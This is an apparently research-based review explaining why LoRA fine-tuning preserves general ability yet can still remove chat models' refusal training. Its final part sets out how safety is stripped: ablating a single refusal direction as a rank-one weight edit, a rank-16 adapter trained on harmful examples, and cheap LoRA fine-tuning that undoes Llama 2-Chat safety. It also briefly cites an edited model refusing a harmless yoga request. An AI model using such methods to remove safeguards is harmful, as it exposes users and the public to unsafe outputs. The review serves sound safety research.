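# Why low-rank fine-tuning forgets less yet still removes safety training

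## Low-rank adapters, refusal training and how forgetting is measured

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to train a language model further without retraining all of its weights, the numbers that make up the network. Full fine-tuning, the older method, can change every weight. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on, the adapter, which can alter each weight matrix only in a restricted way. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) proposed the method at Microsoft in *LoRA*, mainly to save memory and storage. For GPT-3, it reduced a fine-tuned copy from 350 gigabytes to an adapter file of 35 megabytes.

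The restriction also seems to reduce forgetting. A model trained on programming tends to get worse at other things it could do before, and Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024) found in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* that LoRA causes less of this forgetting than full fine-tuning. Surprisingly, LoRA can still remove a chat model's safety training, even though it preserves general knowledge comparatively well. Adapters of rank 16 are enough to make a chat model stop refusing harmful requests, and so are edits of rank one, the smallest rank possible.

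### The adapter and its arithmetic

Take one weight matrix W from the model, with d rows and k columns. Full fine-tuning may change all d × k of its entries. LoRA leaves W fixed and learns two thin matrices: B, with d rows and r columns, and A, with r rows and k columns. The model then runs on

W′ = W + (α/r) · BA

where r is the rank, which someone picks before training, and α is a constant that scales the result. B starts at zero and A at random values, so the product is zero at first and the model begins training exactly as it was. Afterwards one can add the product into W and discard the adapter, which leaves an ordinary model of the original size and speed.

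A typical weight matrix W in a model with seven billion weights is 4,096 by 4,096, so it holds about 16.8 million weights. At rank 1, B and A have 4,096 entries each, so LoRA trains 8,192 numbers, or about 0.05% as many as W holds. At rank 16 it trains 131,072, or about 0.8%. B and A together would hold as many numbers as W only at rank 2,048.

Those counts are small, but they can be large compared with the amount of information in the training data. *LoRA Without Regret*, from Thinking Machines, reports that a rank-1 adapter on every weight matrix of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, has 3 million trainable numbers. It estimates that a reinforcement-learning run on 10,000 maths problems, with 32 attempts at each and about one bit of feedback per attempt, supplies about 320,000 bits. In experiments of that kind, rank 1 did as well as full fine-tuning. LoRA also matched full fine-tuning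 in supervised training on small and medium-sized datasets.

### Rank counts directions, and size is something else

A low-rank change to a model's weights is not necessarily a small one. Two updates can illustrate this, where an update is the weights after a stage of training minus the weights before it. Both are two-by-two matrices. P has a 2 in every position, and Q has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere.

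P has rank one. It is the product of a column (1, 1) and a row (2, 2), so every output is a multiple of (1, 1). The input (1, 1) gives (4, 4). The input (1, −1) gives zero, so adding P to a layer doesn't change the layer's output for that input or any multiple of it. Q has rank two and returns every input unchanged, so adding it changes the layer's output for every nonzero input.

Yet P is the bigger update. Size is usually measured by the update norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The norm is 4 for P and about 1.4 for Q. P also changes all four weights, while Q changes two. A rank-one update can change every weight in a matrix, by any amount, but it can't change them independently of one another.

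Singular value decomposition generalises the example. It splits any matrix into rank-one pieces, called singular directions, and orders them from strongest to weakest. Each piece has an input direction, an output direction and a strength (its singular value). P has a single piece of strength 4, and Q has two of strength 1. The squared strengths add up to the squared norm, as *Post-Optimization Adaptive Rank Allocation for LoRA* (2026) points out in explaining which pieces of an adapter can be dropped. An update of rank r has at most r pieces. A rank-16 update to a layer 4,096 wide therefore has at most 16 input directions, and it changes nothing for any input that lies wholly within the other 4,080. This is probably the best simple reason to expect LoRA to preserve a model's other abilities, but it is a rough one, because real inputs mix many directions and nearly always have some component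 along the sixteen.

In one layer of GPT-3, Hu and colleagues measured a norm of 61.95 for the original matrix, 6.91 for a rank-4 update and 3.57 for a rank-64 update. One layer of one model can't establish that higher rank generally makes updates smaller, but these figures do show that rank doesn't determine an update's size. This is partly because the formula divides BA, a sum of r rank-one products, by r, which turns the sum into an average. Thinking Machines used this to show that the expected first step of training is the same at every rank, and *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (2026) attributes the magnitude of the update mainly to α.

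The literature is inconsistent on whether a LoRA update must be smaller than one from full fine-tuning. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports a LoRA update about a seventh the size of the full fine-tuning update and calls it smaller "by construction". *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) gives an argument for this claim. It says that keeping only the strongest few components of the full update leaves a smaller update, and that LoRA approximates this smaller update. The first step is true by arithmetic, but the second is a doubtful assumption. Nothing in LoRA's training ties it to the update that full fine-tuning would have found, and *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2024) found that the two methods produce structurally different weights even when they do equally well on the task. LoRA updates may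 well be smaller usually, but low rank doesn't guarantee it, so their size has to be measured in each case.

The chosen rank is also a poor guide to how many directions an update uses. Sawada and Goyal (2026), in *Maximizing Capacity Utilization of LoRA Adapters for Mitigating the Learning-Forgetting Trade-off*, compute an effective rank by dividing each singular value by the total, taking the entropy of the resulting shares, and raising e to that power. Q, whose two singular values are equal, has an effective rank of 2, while singular values of 3 and 1 would give about 1.75. Their adapters with a permitted rank of 896 had an effective rank of about 361. Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Spectral Rank Certification for Foundation Model Adapters*, audited 26 public adapters with a different statistical method and also found that effective rank was usually far below the nominal rank. So a rank-16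 adapter that removes refusal may produce most of that effect with fewer than sixteen directions.

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), an unusually full public account of how one family of models was built, reports using 5.5 trillion tokens in the first stage of training its 32-billion-weight model. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text but does not consistently answer questions or refuse to answer them.

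In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune the base model on prompts paired with good responses. Safety training, often done in the same run, adds harmful prompts paired with refusals. The training objective is the same for refusals as for other responses: to raise the probability of each token of the target response, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Refusals can be a small share of the training data. In the supervised data for the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Think model, safety prompts make up 89,642 of 2,268,468 examples, or about 4%. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a share of roughly 5% was often enough for a model to respond safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

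Most developers then add preference training, which shows the model two answers to one prompt and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a version in which the model generates both answers. If its samples for a harmful prompt include a refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the preferred one. Reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs, usually comes last. The effect of these later stages on safety varies. The 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct model scored 89.5 on its developers' safety tests after supervised training, 89.9 after preference training and 87.6 at the end, so the later stages brought no lasting gain. The Think model of the same size, which writes out its reasoning before answering, rose from 65.8 to 70.7 over the same stages.

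Models can learn some safety behaviour earlier, during pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) added passages of safety reflection to the pretraining text, which cut the share of attacks that succeeded on the base model from 9.9% to 2.9%, or to 1.0% in a variant, before any fine-tuning. But models usually learn to refuse late in training, from thousands of examples, after they have acquired their knowledge from trillions of tokens.

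Later training can weaken or remove refusal, and the content of that training matters a great deal. Harmful fine-tuning uses examples of compliance with harmful requests, so the data directly teach the opposite of refusal. Benign fine-tuning uses data with no harmful content, such as school maths problems, and any loss of refusal is a side effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, cite several earlier studies in which benign data also weakened refusal. Losing refusal after training on maths problems looks like ordinary forgetting, but a model that loses it after training on compliant answers may simply have learned what the examples teach.

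### Accuracy on one side, refusals on the other

Researchers who study forgetting and researchers who study safety use the word "loss" for quite different measurements. Biderman and colleagues define forgetting as a drop in average accuracy on three multiple-choice tests. HellaSwag asks for the most plausible continuation of a described event, WinoGrande asks which noun an ambiguous pronoun refers to, and ARC-Challenge consists of grade-school science questions. Shuttleworth and colleagues use the same three tests for their larger models. The scorer takes the option to which the model gives the highest probability as its answer, so the model doesn't write anything. Guessing would score about a third on average, so only accuracy above that level indicates ability.

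Forgetting can also be measured by perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a sample of text better. This measure can rank methods differently from others. Sawada and Goyal trained a model of half a billion weights on a mixture of tasks and then tested it on Wikipedia text. Perplexity was 19.6 after LoRA and 16.6 after a single run that trained the same layers in full, so LoRA forgot more by this measure. However, the adapters had rank 896, the highest that the model's matrices allow, so the result provides little evidence about low-rank adapters.

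None of these scores measures whether a model still refuses harmful requests. Biderman and colleagues started from the base version of Llama 2, which had no refusal training to lose, and a chat model could in principle keep its full HellaSwag score while complying with every harmful request. The findings that low-rank fine-tuning forgets less and that it removes safety training therefore don't contradict each other outright, because they come from different models and different tests.

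Safety researchers test a chat model by sending it a list of harmful requests and letting it write full responses. The refusal rate is the share of requests it declines. The attack success rate is either the share it doesn't decline or the share it answers harmfully, depending on the scorer.

Counting generated answers makes the reading jumpy. A model writes one token at a time and each token depends on those before it, so the opening words largely settle whether the rest is a refusal. Suppose that on some request an opening that leads to refusal has a probability of 55%, and one that leads to compliance has 45%. If the model always takes the likelier token, it refuses every time. Move ten points of probability from the first opening to the second and it complies every time. (If it instead picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, the refusal rate moves by only ten points,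 and Vishnubhotla and colleagues note earlier evidence that such generation settings affect safety scores substantially.)

The answer to a multiple-choice question can flip in the same way, but HellaSwag questions have little in common. A training run that makes some right answers wrong will usually also make some wrong answers right, so the average moves slowly. The requests in a refusal test all depend on the same choice, whether to refuse or comply, so a general shift in that choice can change the results on much of the test in the same direction. This difference alone could explain some of the apparent contrast between robust knowledge and fragile refusal, without any assumption about where the weights store either.

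### When refusal and harmfulness disagree

Different safety measures also give conflicting results, partly because a safe answer need not be a refusal. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a reward that multiplies a safety score by a helpfulness score. An answer that gives only general, harmless information can earn a high reward without being a refusal. A scorer that counts refusals may mark that answer as a failure, while one that looks for harm will pass it.

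Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested how much such choices matter. They fine-tuned four chat models, with one to eight billion weights, on five benign datasets, using LoRA at ranks 16 and 64. They then gave each model 1,840 unsafe requests from four benchmarks and scored the answers with two automatic judges. The SORRY-Bench judge classifies whether an answer complies with the request, and Meta's Llama Guard 3 classifies whether the exchange is harmful. After training on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates for all four models, so some answers complied with the request and were still safe. For the smallest model, harmfulness fell over five passes through the data while compliance rose.

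Incoherent answers were a bigger problem. Two of the datasets have answers of a single letter or word, and some models overfitted to that format so badly that they answered harmful requests the same way. One model replied "FALSE" to a request for help destroying evidence of a murder. Llama Guard classified that reply as unsafe, along with many other meaningless ones. The harmfulness rate of the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 6.8% to 35.8% after training on multiple-choice science questions, probably in large part because the model could no longer hold a conversation. Counting refusals would also be misleading here, because a single-letter reply would be counted as a failure to refuse.

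The choice of benchmark could also reverse the result. After training on maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B looked safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on a set of requests picked for clearly harmful intent. Its harmfulness rate over all 1,840 requests rose from 5.1% to 6.9%, while training on the same data lowered the four-billion-weight Qwen model's rate from 27.0% to 8.5%. Claims about benign fine-tuning that rest on differences of a few percentage points therefore deserve suspicion. The study covers only small models, benign data and LoRA. It gives much less reason to doubt results in which a model goes from refusing nearly every request to refusing almost none, as long as its answers make sense. To check this, Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting the perplexity of a model's answers alongside its safety scores.

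## The evidence that low-rank adapters forget less

The claim that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning rests mainly on one set of experiments with one model. Biderman and colleagues took the base version of Llama-2-7B, a seven-billion-weight model from Meta, and trained it further on programming and on mathematics. For each subject, they tried both continued pretraining and instruction tuning. The continued pretraining used up to 20 billion tokens of raw text (Python code, or web pages containing mathematics). The instruction tuning used much smaller sets of questions and answers, with 73 million tokens for code and 103 million for mathematics, and repeated them up to 16 times.

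For each dataset and length of training, they trained one model with full fine-tuning and three with LoRA, at ranks 16, 64 and 256. They searched for a good learning rate, which sets how far the weights move at each step, for each method separately, because a bad one can make either method look worse than it is. They measured learning with HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. They measured forgetting with average accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which the table calls "old tests". The scores come from the end of the pretraining runs and from the fourth pass through the instruction data.

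| Training | Test | Full | Rank 256 | Rank 64 | Rank 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code, pretraining | Old tests | 0.545 | 0.617 | 0.626 | 0.635 |
| | HumanEval | 0.263 | 0.224 | 0.196 | 0.162 |
| Code, instructions | Old tests | 0.512 | 0.631 | 0.632 | 0.652 |
| | HumanEval | 0.470 | 0.498 | 0.417 | 0.358 |
| Maths, pretraining | Old tests | 0.618 | 0.616 | 0.627 | 0.637 |
| | GSM8K | 0.293 | 0.202 | 0.163 | 0.158 |
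| Maths, instructions | Old tests | 0.590 | 0.599 | 0.608 | 0.616 |
| | GSM8K | 0.642 | 0.625 | 0.624 | 0.580 |

On code, every LoRA model kept more of its old ability than the fully fine-tuned one. After pretraining on Python, the rank 256 model scored 0.617 on tests of that ability, and the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.545. Longer instruction tuning made both methods forget more. By the sixteenth pass through the code questions, the score had fallen to 0.414 with full fine-tuning and 0.509 at rank 64. The LoRA models scored about 0.65 after one pass, and guessing would score about 0.33. Relative to that range, full fine-tuning had lost roughly three quarters of the ability these tests can detect, and rank 64 had lost somewhat less than half.

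On mathematics, the two methods scored nearly the same when the rank was high. Even after 16 passes, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.559 and the rank-256 model scored 0.567. Biderman and colleagues point out that the mathematical web pages consist largely of English sentences, so training on them probably changes what the model originally learned less than training on Python does.

LoRA also learned less, sometimes much less. At rank 16, the model scored 0.143 on HumanEval after 250 million tokens of Python and 0.162 after 20 billion. The rank-16 model trained on the mathematical pages ended at 0.158 on GSM8K, up from 0.145 before fine-tuning. Biderman and colleagues call it trivial that a model forgets little when it has barely changed. The useful test is whether LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning when both have learned the same amount.

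### Comparing models that learned equally well

In code instruction tuning it clearly did. The rank-256 model reached 0.498 on HumanEval after four passes, and full fine-tuning reached 0.497 after eight. At those points the LoRA model scored 0.631 on the old tests and the fully fine-tuned model 0.446. This is the best evidence in the study. (A finer test with more varied sampling put full fine-tuning a little ahead on programming, so "equally well" is approximate, but a gap of 18 points leaves room for that.)

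In code pretraining, LoRA's advantage mostly disappears under the same comparison. The rank-256 model needed all 20 billion tokens to reach 0.224 on HumanEval, while full fine-tuning had reached 0.218 after four billion. At those points, LoRA scored 0.617 on the old tests and full fine-tuning scored 0.599, a difference of about two points instead of seven. The listed settings also give both methods the same learning rate in this run, although Biderman and colleagues recommend a rate about ten times higher for LoRA in instruction tuning. Some of LoRA's apparent protection here may therefore come from weaker training.

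In mathematics, full fine-tuning had the better trade-off between learning and forgetting. After two passes through the instruction data, it scored 0.641 on GSM8K and 0.599 on the old tests. After four passes, the rank-256 model also scored 0.599 on the old tests, but only 0.625 on GSM8K. In pretraining, full fine-tuning learned far more than any adapter and forgot no more than rank 256 did. Biderman and colleagues conclude, with caveats, that LoRA offers the better trade-off for code and full fine-tuning for mathematics.

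They also tested whether other ways of constraining training would reduce forgetting as much as LoRA. They fine-tuned models on the code instructions with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly towards zero at each step, or attention dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. These models forgot about as much as those trained with plain full fine-tuning. Models trained with LoRA at rank 256 learned as much and forgot less, so limiting the rank reduced forgetting in a way that these two common methods did not.

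All of these runs started from the base model, which had no refusal behavior to lose, and the researchers did not measure safety. They came closest to building a chat model in a further experiment, which used Tülu-v2-mix, a dataset of about 326,000 examples of conversation, reasoning, science and code. They tested the resulting models on MT-bench, in which GPT-4 grades 80 two-turn conversations. Every LoRA model, including those at rank 16, scored within one standard error of full fine-tuning. Rank 16 therefore seems to be enough to train a base model to hold a passable conversation, though 80 conversations are too few to reveal small differences.

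Forgetting on this mixture was mild, and LoRA had no advantage at first. After two passes, the fully fine-tuned model scored 0.660 on the old tests and the LoRA models scored between 0.649 and 0.653. After six passes, the fully fine-tuned model had dropped to 0.621, while the rank-16 LoRA model scored 0.657. Someone who trains briefly on varied chat data, as many LoRA users do, might see no difference in forgetting.

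### The rank of a full update

One possible reason that a low-rank restriction limits both learning and forgetting is that full fine-tuning makes changes that an adapter can't represent. Biderman and colleagues split the update from full fine-tuning on Python into singular directions and counted how many they needed to account for 90% of its squared norm. They needed more than 1,500 for one 4,096 by 4,096 matrix. Across the model, the counts were 10 to 100 times the usual rank of an adapter. They were already that high at the earliest checkpoint, after 250 million tokens, and they rose with further training.

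A high count of directions does not imply that the model needed all of them to learn Python. Biderman and colleagues got a similar spread of singular values by adding faint random noise to a random matrix, and noise has high rank without encoding any skill. They also note that a low-rank solution might exist even though full fine-tuning does not usually find one. They ran this analysis only on continued pretraining. Updates from instruction tuning, which is closer to refusal training, might have a lower rank. In that setting, an adapter of rank 256 was enough to match full fine-tuning on code.

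### When LoRA learns as much as full fine-tuning

How much less low-rank adapters learn depends heavily on how much there is to learn. An adapter should fall behind full fine-tuning only when the training data contain more information than it can hold, and the datasets used for later training are usually small. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, September 2025) puts these datasets at a gigabit or a megabit, compared with a terabit of weights in the largest models.

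LoRA's good results on such data depend on the training setup. Thinking Machines found that the adapters should cover the feed-forward layers as well as the attention layers, and Biderman and colleagues also found that adapters on attention alone learned less. Large batches (many examples per training step) hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning. Raising the rank doesn't fix this, because the problem comes from training a product of two matrices. The best learning rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. With the right configuration, Thinking Machines matched full fine-tuning with about 67% of the computation.

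These results about learning make the question about forgetting more pressing. If LoRA forgot less only because it learned less, that advantage would disappear in the cases where LoRA works best.

Shuttleworth and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019, on six classification tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Their paper was first posted in 2024 and published at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2025. On four tasks, every LoRA model from rank 1 to rank 64 scored within about one percentage point of full fine-tuning. On the other two, the differences stayed below four points. They then measured how well each model could still fill in hidden words in a sample of its pretraining text. Full fine-tuning had damaged this ability more than LoRA had on all six tasks. So LoRA can forget less without learning less, at least in a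 small model on easy tasks.

### Intruder dimensions

Shuttleworth and colleagues also looked for the cause of the forgetting that remains. They compared the singular directions of each weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, this time using the whole matrix rather than only the update. After full fine-tuning, the strongest directions still closely matched the original ones. After LoRA, the strongest directions included new ones that resembled none of the originals. Shuttleworth and colleagues called these new directions intruder dimensions.

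A singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix is an intruder if its highest cosine similarity with any singular vector of the original matrix is below a chosen threshold. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. The paper counted intruders among the ten singular vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, and repeated the count for a range of thresholds.

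A direction can be unlike all the original ones, even though together they span the whole space, if it has only a small component along each of them. In two dimensions, any direction has a cosine of at least 0.71, in absolute value, with one of two perpendicular axes. With n perpendicular axes, that minimum falls to 1/√n, which is about 0.016 for n = 4,096. This also suggests how LoRA produces intruders. Adding one strong rank-one piece in a random direction to a large matrix should create an intruder, because a random direction in so large a space is almost perpendicular to every original one.

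Shuttleworth and colleagues found intruder dimensions in Llama-2-7B adapters with ranks up to 256. An adapter of rank 2,048 trained on maths had none among the strongest directions, and full fine-tuning almost never produced any.

To test whether intruders cause forgetting, they weakened them after training and left everything else alone. If W₀ is the original matrix, ΔW the update, and u, σ and v the output direction, strength and input direction of the strongest intruder, the edited matrix is

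W = W₀ + ΔW + (λ − 1) · σuvᵀ

Setting λ = 1 changes nothing, and setting λ = 0 removes the intruder. In a rank-256 model trained on mathematics, λ = 0.3 removed a third of the forgetting, measured as the increase in loss on pretraining-like text, and lowered maths accuracy by only 0.1%. In a RoBERTa model trained at rank 8 to spot duplicate questions, λ = 0.7 also removed a third of the forgetting and did not lower accuracy. As a control, weakening an original direction of similar strength in the RoBERTa models increased forgetting, so the benefit doesn't come from shrinking strong directions in general.

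This is good evidence that intruders contribute to forgetting, but the abstract's claim that the forgetting is "vastly localized" to them is stronger than these results support. In the models trained on code instructions, setting λ = 0.3 removed 38% of the forgetting at rank 16 and only about 13% at ranks 64 and 256. At rank 16 on mathematics it removed nearly half, but accuracy fell by 15%. These experiments weakened only one intruder per matrix, so the others may account for more. Full fine-tuning, however, forgets more than LoRA in most of these comparisons and has almost no intruders among its strongest directions, so its forgetting must have some other source.

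### Where the advantage reverses

Shuttleworth and colleagues also found conditions in which LoRA forgets more than full fine-tuning. They trained RoBERTa at rank 8 on one task at several learning rates. After five passes through the data, the accuracies were similar, but higher learning rates had produced more intruders and more forgetting. At the high end of the range, LoRA had forgotten more than full fine-tuning. The rank correlation between the number of intruders and the amount of forgetting was 0.97 across these runs and 0.59 for Llama-2-7B.

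This exception could easily matter in practice. Biderman and colleagues advise using the highest learning rate at which LoRA still trains stably, and Thinking Machines put the best rate at ten times that of full fine-tuning. Anyone who picks a rate for fast learning is therefore moving towards the range where LoRA's advantage in forgetting shrinks. The advantage doesn't always vanish there, since Biderman and colleagues followed their own advice in code instruction tuning and still found much less forgetting. But accuracy on the new task can't be used to detect forgetting, because it hardly varied between runs that forgot little and runs that forgot a lot.

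The scaling constant α has a similar effect. Shuttleworth and colleagues compared adapters whose α grew with rank to adapters with α fixed at 8. Both reached about the same accuracy on the new tasks, but with α fixed, high-rank adapters used fewer effective directions, had more intruders and forgot more.

Training on several tasks in a row also reversed the result. Shuttleworth and colleagues trained RoBERTa on six tasks in sequence, merging each adapter into the weights before starting the next. LoRA and full fine-tuning did equally well on the first task. As training continued, LoRA forgot earlier tasks faster than full fine-tuning at every rank, and the lowest ranks forgot fastest. Biderman and colleagues had found the opposite ordering. Each new adapter added its own intruder dimensions to those already in the weights.

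This experiment may be more relevant to refusal than the HellaSwag scores, because it measures the loss of something the model learned in fine-tuning, and refusal is usually learned at that stage too. The parallel is loose, however, because RoBERTa is a small classifier and the researchers retrained its final layer for each old task before testing it. They measured how much useful information the model still contained, whereas a chat model that has stopped refusing gets no such retraining before someone sends it a harmful request.

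### Same rank, different forgetting

Two later studies further weaken the link between rank and forgetting. In *Mitigating Forgetting in Low-Rank Adaptation*, Sliwa, Schneider and colleagues (2025) introduce LaLoRA, a method for reducing the forgetting that LoRA still causes. They trained Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K at rank 16. On the same three multiple-choice tests that Biderman and colleagues used, the model scored 60.9% after plain LoRA and 64.9% after LaLoRA. Its maths score was 24.8% with plain LoRA and 24.0% with LaLoRA, a difference well within the variation between runs.

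Before training, LaLoRA estimates the curvature for each adapter weight, which is how sharply the loss on old material would rise if that weight moved. During training, it adds a penalty to the loss equal to the sum of each weight's squared change multiplied by its curvature. This restricts the weights that matter most for the old material and lets the others move freely. The rank stays at 16 throughout. At least four points of plain LoRA's forgetting were therefore not necessary for learning the maths.

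A simpler penalty, which penalises all weight changes equally, recovered 2.4 of the four points without any loss in maths, so more than half of the gain may come from keeping the update small. Strengthening that penalty further raised the old-test score to 65.7% but cut the maths score to 18.4%. Knowing the curvature helped reduce this trade-off. Sliwa and colleagues estimated curvature from small samples of the same three datasets they used to measure forgetting, which probably makes the method look better than it is. Still, estimating it from WinoGrande alone reduced forgetting on all three.

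Sawada and Goyal changed how many directions an adapter uses at a given rank. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a model with half a billion weights, on a mixture of maths, translation and instructions in Hausa. Raising the rank from 4 to 512 improved the fit to the new data and worsened perplexity on Wikipedia text from 13.6 to 15.5, which agrees with the pattern in the Llama 2 experiments. But the adapters used a smaller share of the permitted rank as it increased. Effective rank was 145 at a permitted rank of 256, and 265 at 512.

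They then added a term to the training objective that rewards an adapter for spreading its update evenly over its directions. At rank 512, this lowered Wikipedia perplexity by about one point and left the fit to the new data almost unchanged. It made little difference at rank 4. In tests on three models, a small weight on this term reduced forgetting at every rank they tried of 16 or higher.

This result counts against the simplest explanation of why LoRA forgets less, which is that changing fewer directions disturbs the model less. The permitted rank stayed the same, and the adapters that used more directions forgot less. The size of the update could also explain the difference. Sawada and Goyal got much of the same benefit by capping the strength of the update's strongest direction, and they acknowledge that their experiments can't separate the effect of the update's size from the effect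 of using more directions.

Sawada and Goyal's results also cast some doubt on intruder dimensions as a general measure of forgetting, because having many unfamiliar directions did not predict forgetting in their models. They calculated how much of each fine-tuned matrix's total strength lay in directions without a close match in the original. The share was 94% after full training of the same layers, 96% after ordinary LoRA and 97% after LoRA with the added term, which forgot far less than ordinary LoRA. This isn't a direct refutation, because Sawada and Goyal counted all directions, while Shuttleworth and colleagues counted the ten strongest. Sawada and Goyal's measure also depends partly on arbitrary choices in the decomposition.

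On this evidence, LoRA will probably preserve more of a model's general ability than full fine-tuning if the model is fine-tuned once, for a fairly long time, at a moderate learning rate, on material unlike its pretraining text. The difference may be negligible with mathematical data or a short run on mixed chat data, and LoRA may forget more than full fine-tuning with a high learning rate or a series of tasks.

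## The evidence that small adapters remove refusal

People often conflate three claims about how easily refusal can be removed. The first is that a low-rank change to a chat model's weights can remove it, which requires only that such a change exists. The second is that ordinary LoRA training on harmful data removes it, and the third is that LoRA training on harmless data sometimes does too. Researchers have tested direct edits at ranks 1 to 6 and 50, harmful fine-tuning at ranks 16 and 64, and benign fine-tuning at ranks 8, 16 and 64.

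The claims also differ in how much they conflict with the finding that LoRA forgets less. A direct edit involves no training, and harmful fine-tuning explicitly trains the model to comply. Only benign fine-tuning resembles ordinary forgetting, and the evidence about it is the least consistent.

### An edit of rank one

A chat model holds a list of several thousand numbers for each token, called an activation, and every layer adds to those numbers. A direction is a fixed pattern across the numbers, and an activation can contain more or less of it. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion weights and found that refusal in each depended on one direction. The original models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers when the researchers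 removed the direction from their activations. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga can be dangerous.

Removing a direction from the activations is equivalent to a particular change in the weights. Let x be an activation and r̂ the refusal direction, scaled to length one. The amount of r̂ in x is r̂ᵀx, so removing it gives

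x′ = x − r̂r̂ᵀx

Now take a weight matrix W that receives an input t and adds its output, Wt, to the activation. Removing r̂ from that output gives Wt − r̂r̂ᵀWt, which is exactly what the following matrix would produce:

W′ = W − r̂r̂ᵀW

The update, −r̂(r̂ᵀW), is one column multiplied by one row, so it has rank one. In LoRA's notation, B would be −r̂ and A would be r̂ᵀW. If r̂ pointed along the first coordinate, the edit would set the first row of W to zero and leave the other rows unchanged. Making this edit to every matrix that adds to the activations prevents the model from adding any component along r̂, which has the same result as removing that component from the activations directly.

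"Rank one" here means rank one per matrix, and the edit touches matrices throughout the model. It is still a very restricted change, because all of the matrices share the same r̂ and the other factor comes from W itself. In a model 4,096 wide, 4,096 numbers specify the whole edit, half as many as a rank-one adapter has for a single square matrix of that width. The edit is probably small in size too. Its norm in each matrix is the length of the row r̂ᵀW, and if W's squared norm were spread evenly over 4,096 output directions, that would be 1/64 of the norm of W. (Real matrices are less even than this, so the true share could be larger or smaller.)

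### The edit beside a rank-16 adapter

Arditi and colleagues also trained a rank-16 LoRA adapter for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model on 243 harmful examples and compared it with removing the direction. The table gives the share of harmful requests refused, the share of answers that Llama Guard 2 classified as safe, and two measures of general damage: the model's loss on web text and its loss on answers that the original model had given to harmless requests. Lower loss means better prediction.

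| Llama 3 8B | Refused | Judged safe | Loss on web text | Loss on original answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95% | 97% | 2.348 | 0.195 |
| Rank-one edit | 1% | 15% | 2.362 | 0.213 |
| Rank-16 adapter | 0% | 8% | 2.382 | 0.273 |

Both changes nearly eliminated refusal, and neither did much damage to general prediction. The rank-one edit raised perplexity on web text by about 1.4%, and the adapter raised it by about 3.5%. The difference was larger on the original model's own answers, at about 2% for the edit and 8% for the adapter. That difference can't be attributed to rank alone, because the adapter was also trained on a set of written answers. Its loss on Alpaca fell from 1.912 to 1.626, and Arditi and colleagues suspect this happened because those answers resembled Alpaca's. So the fine-tuned model had probably picked up a new style as well as losing refusal.

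Some of the gap between 1% refused and 15% judged safe comes from answers that are neither refusals nor harmful. For example, when asked for proof that the Earth is flat, the edited 70-billion-weight Llama 3 explained that the Earth is round.

Arditi and colleagues also ran the edited models on HellaSwag (in a 400-question version), WinoGrande and ARC, much the same tests that Biderman and colleagues used to measure forgetting. Llama 3 8B averaged 73.3% before the edit and 72.6% after it. By that standard, the model forgot almost nothing, even though the share of harmful requests it refused fell from 95% to 1%. TruthfulQA, which checks whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, was the only test on which all 13 models got worse. Scores fell by 1.0 to 5.9 percentage points, perhaps because its questions on conspiracy theories and stereotypes are close to topics that models learn to refuse.

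### Where the single direction falls short

The edit did not always remove refusal completely. On HarmBench, a set of 159 harmful requests, attacks on the edited 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model succeeded 79.9% of the time with no standing instructions and 22.6% of the time with the model's default instructions, which tell it to be safe. For the 70-billion-weight version, the rates were 62.9% and 4.4%. Instructions made little difference to the edited Qwen models, even when Arditi and colleagues gave them Llama 2's default instructions. So at least some models can still refuse without the direction.

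It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it could stand for something like "harm" or "danger" rather than refusal. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports that reading. It reports a cosine similarity of only about 0.2 between the direction associated with refusing harmful requests and the one associated with refusing harmless requests. If a single direction controlled every kind of refusal, the two should have been close.

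Newer models may be harder to edit, though not reliably so. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, compared an older and a newer release in each of five pairs of models. After direct edits of ranks 1 to 6, the newer release kept between 1 percentage point less refusal and 37 points more than the older one.

### Training on harmful examples

In practice, ordinary training also finds low-rank changes that remove refusal, though the existence of a rank-one edit doesn't imply that it would. Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, used low-rank fine-tuning to cut that model's refusal rate to about 1% for less than $200.

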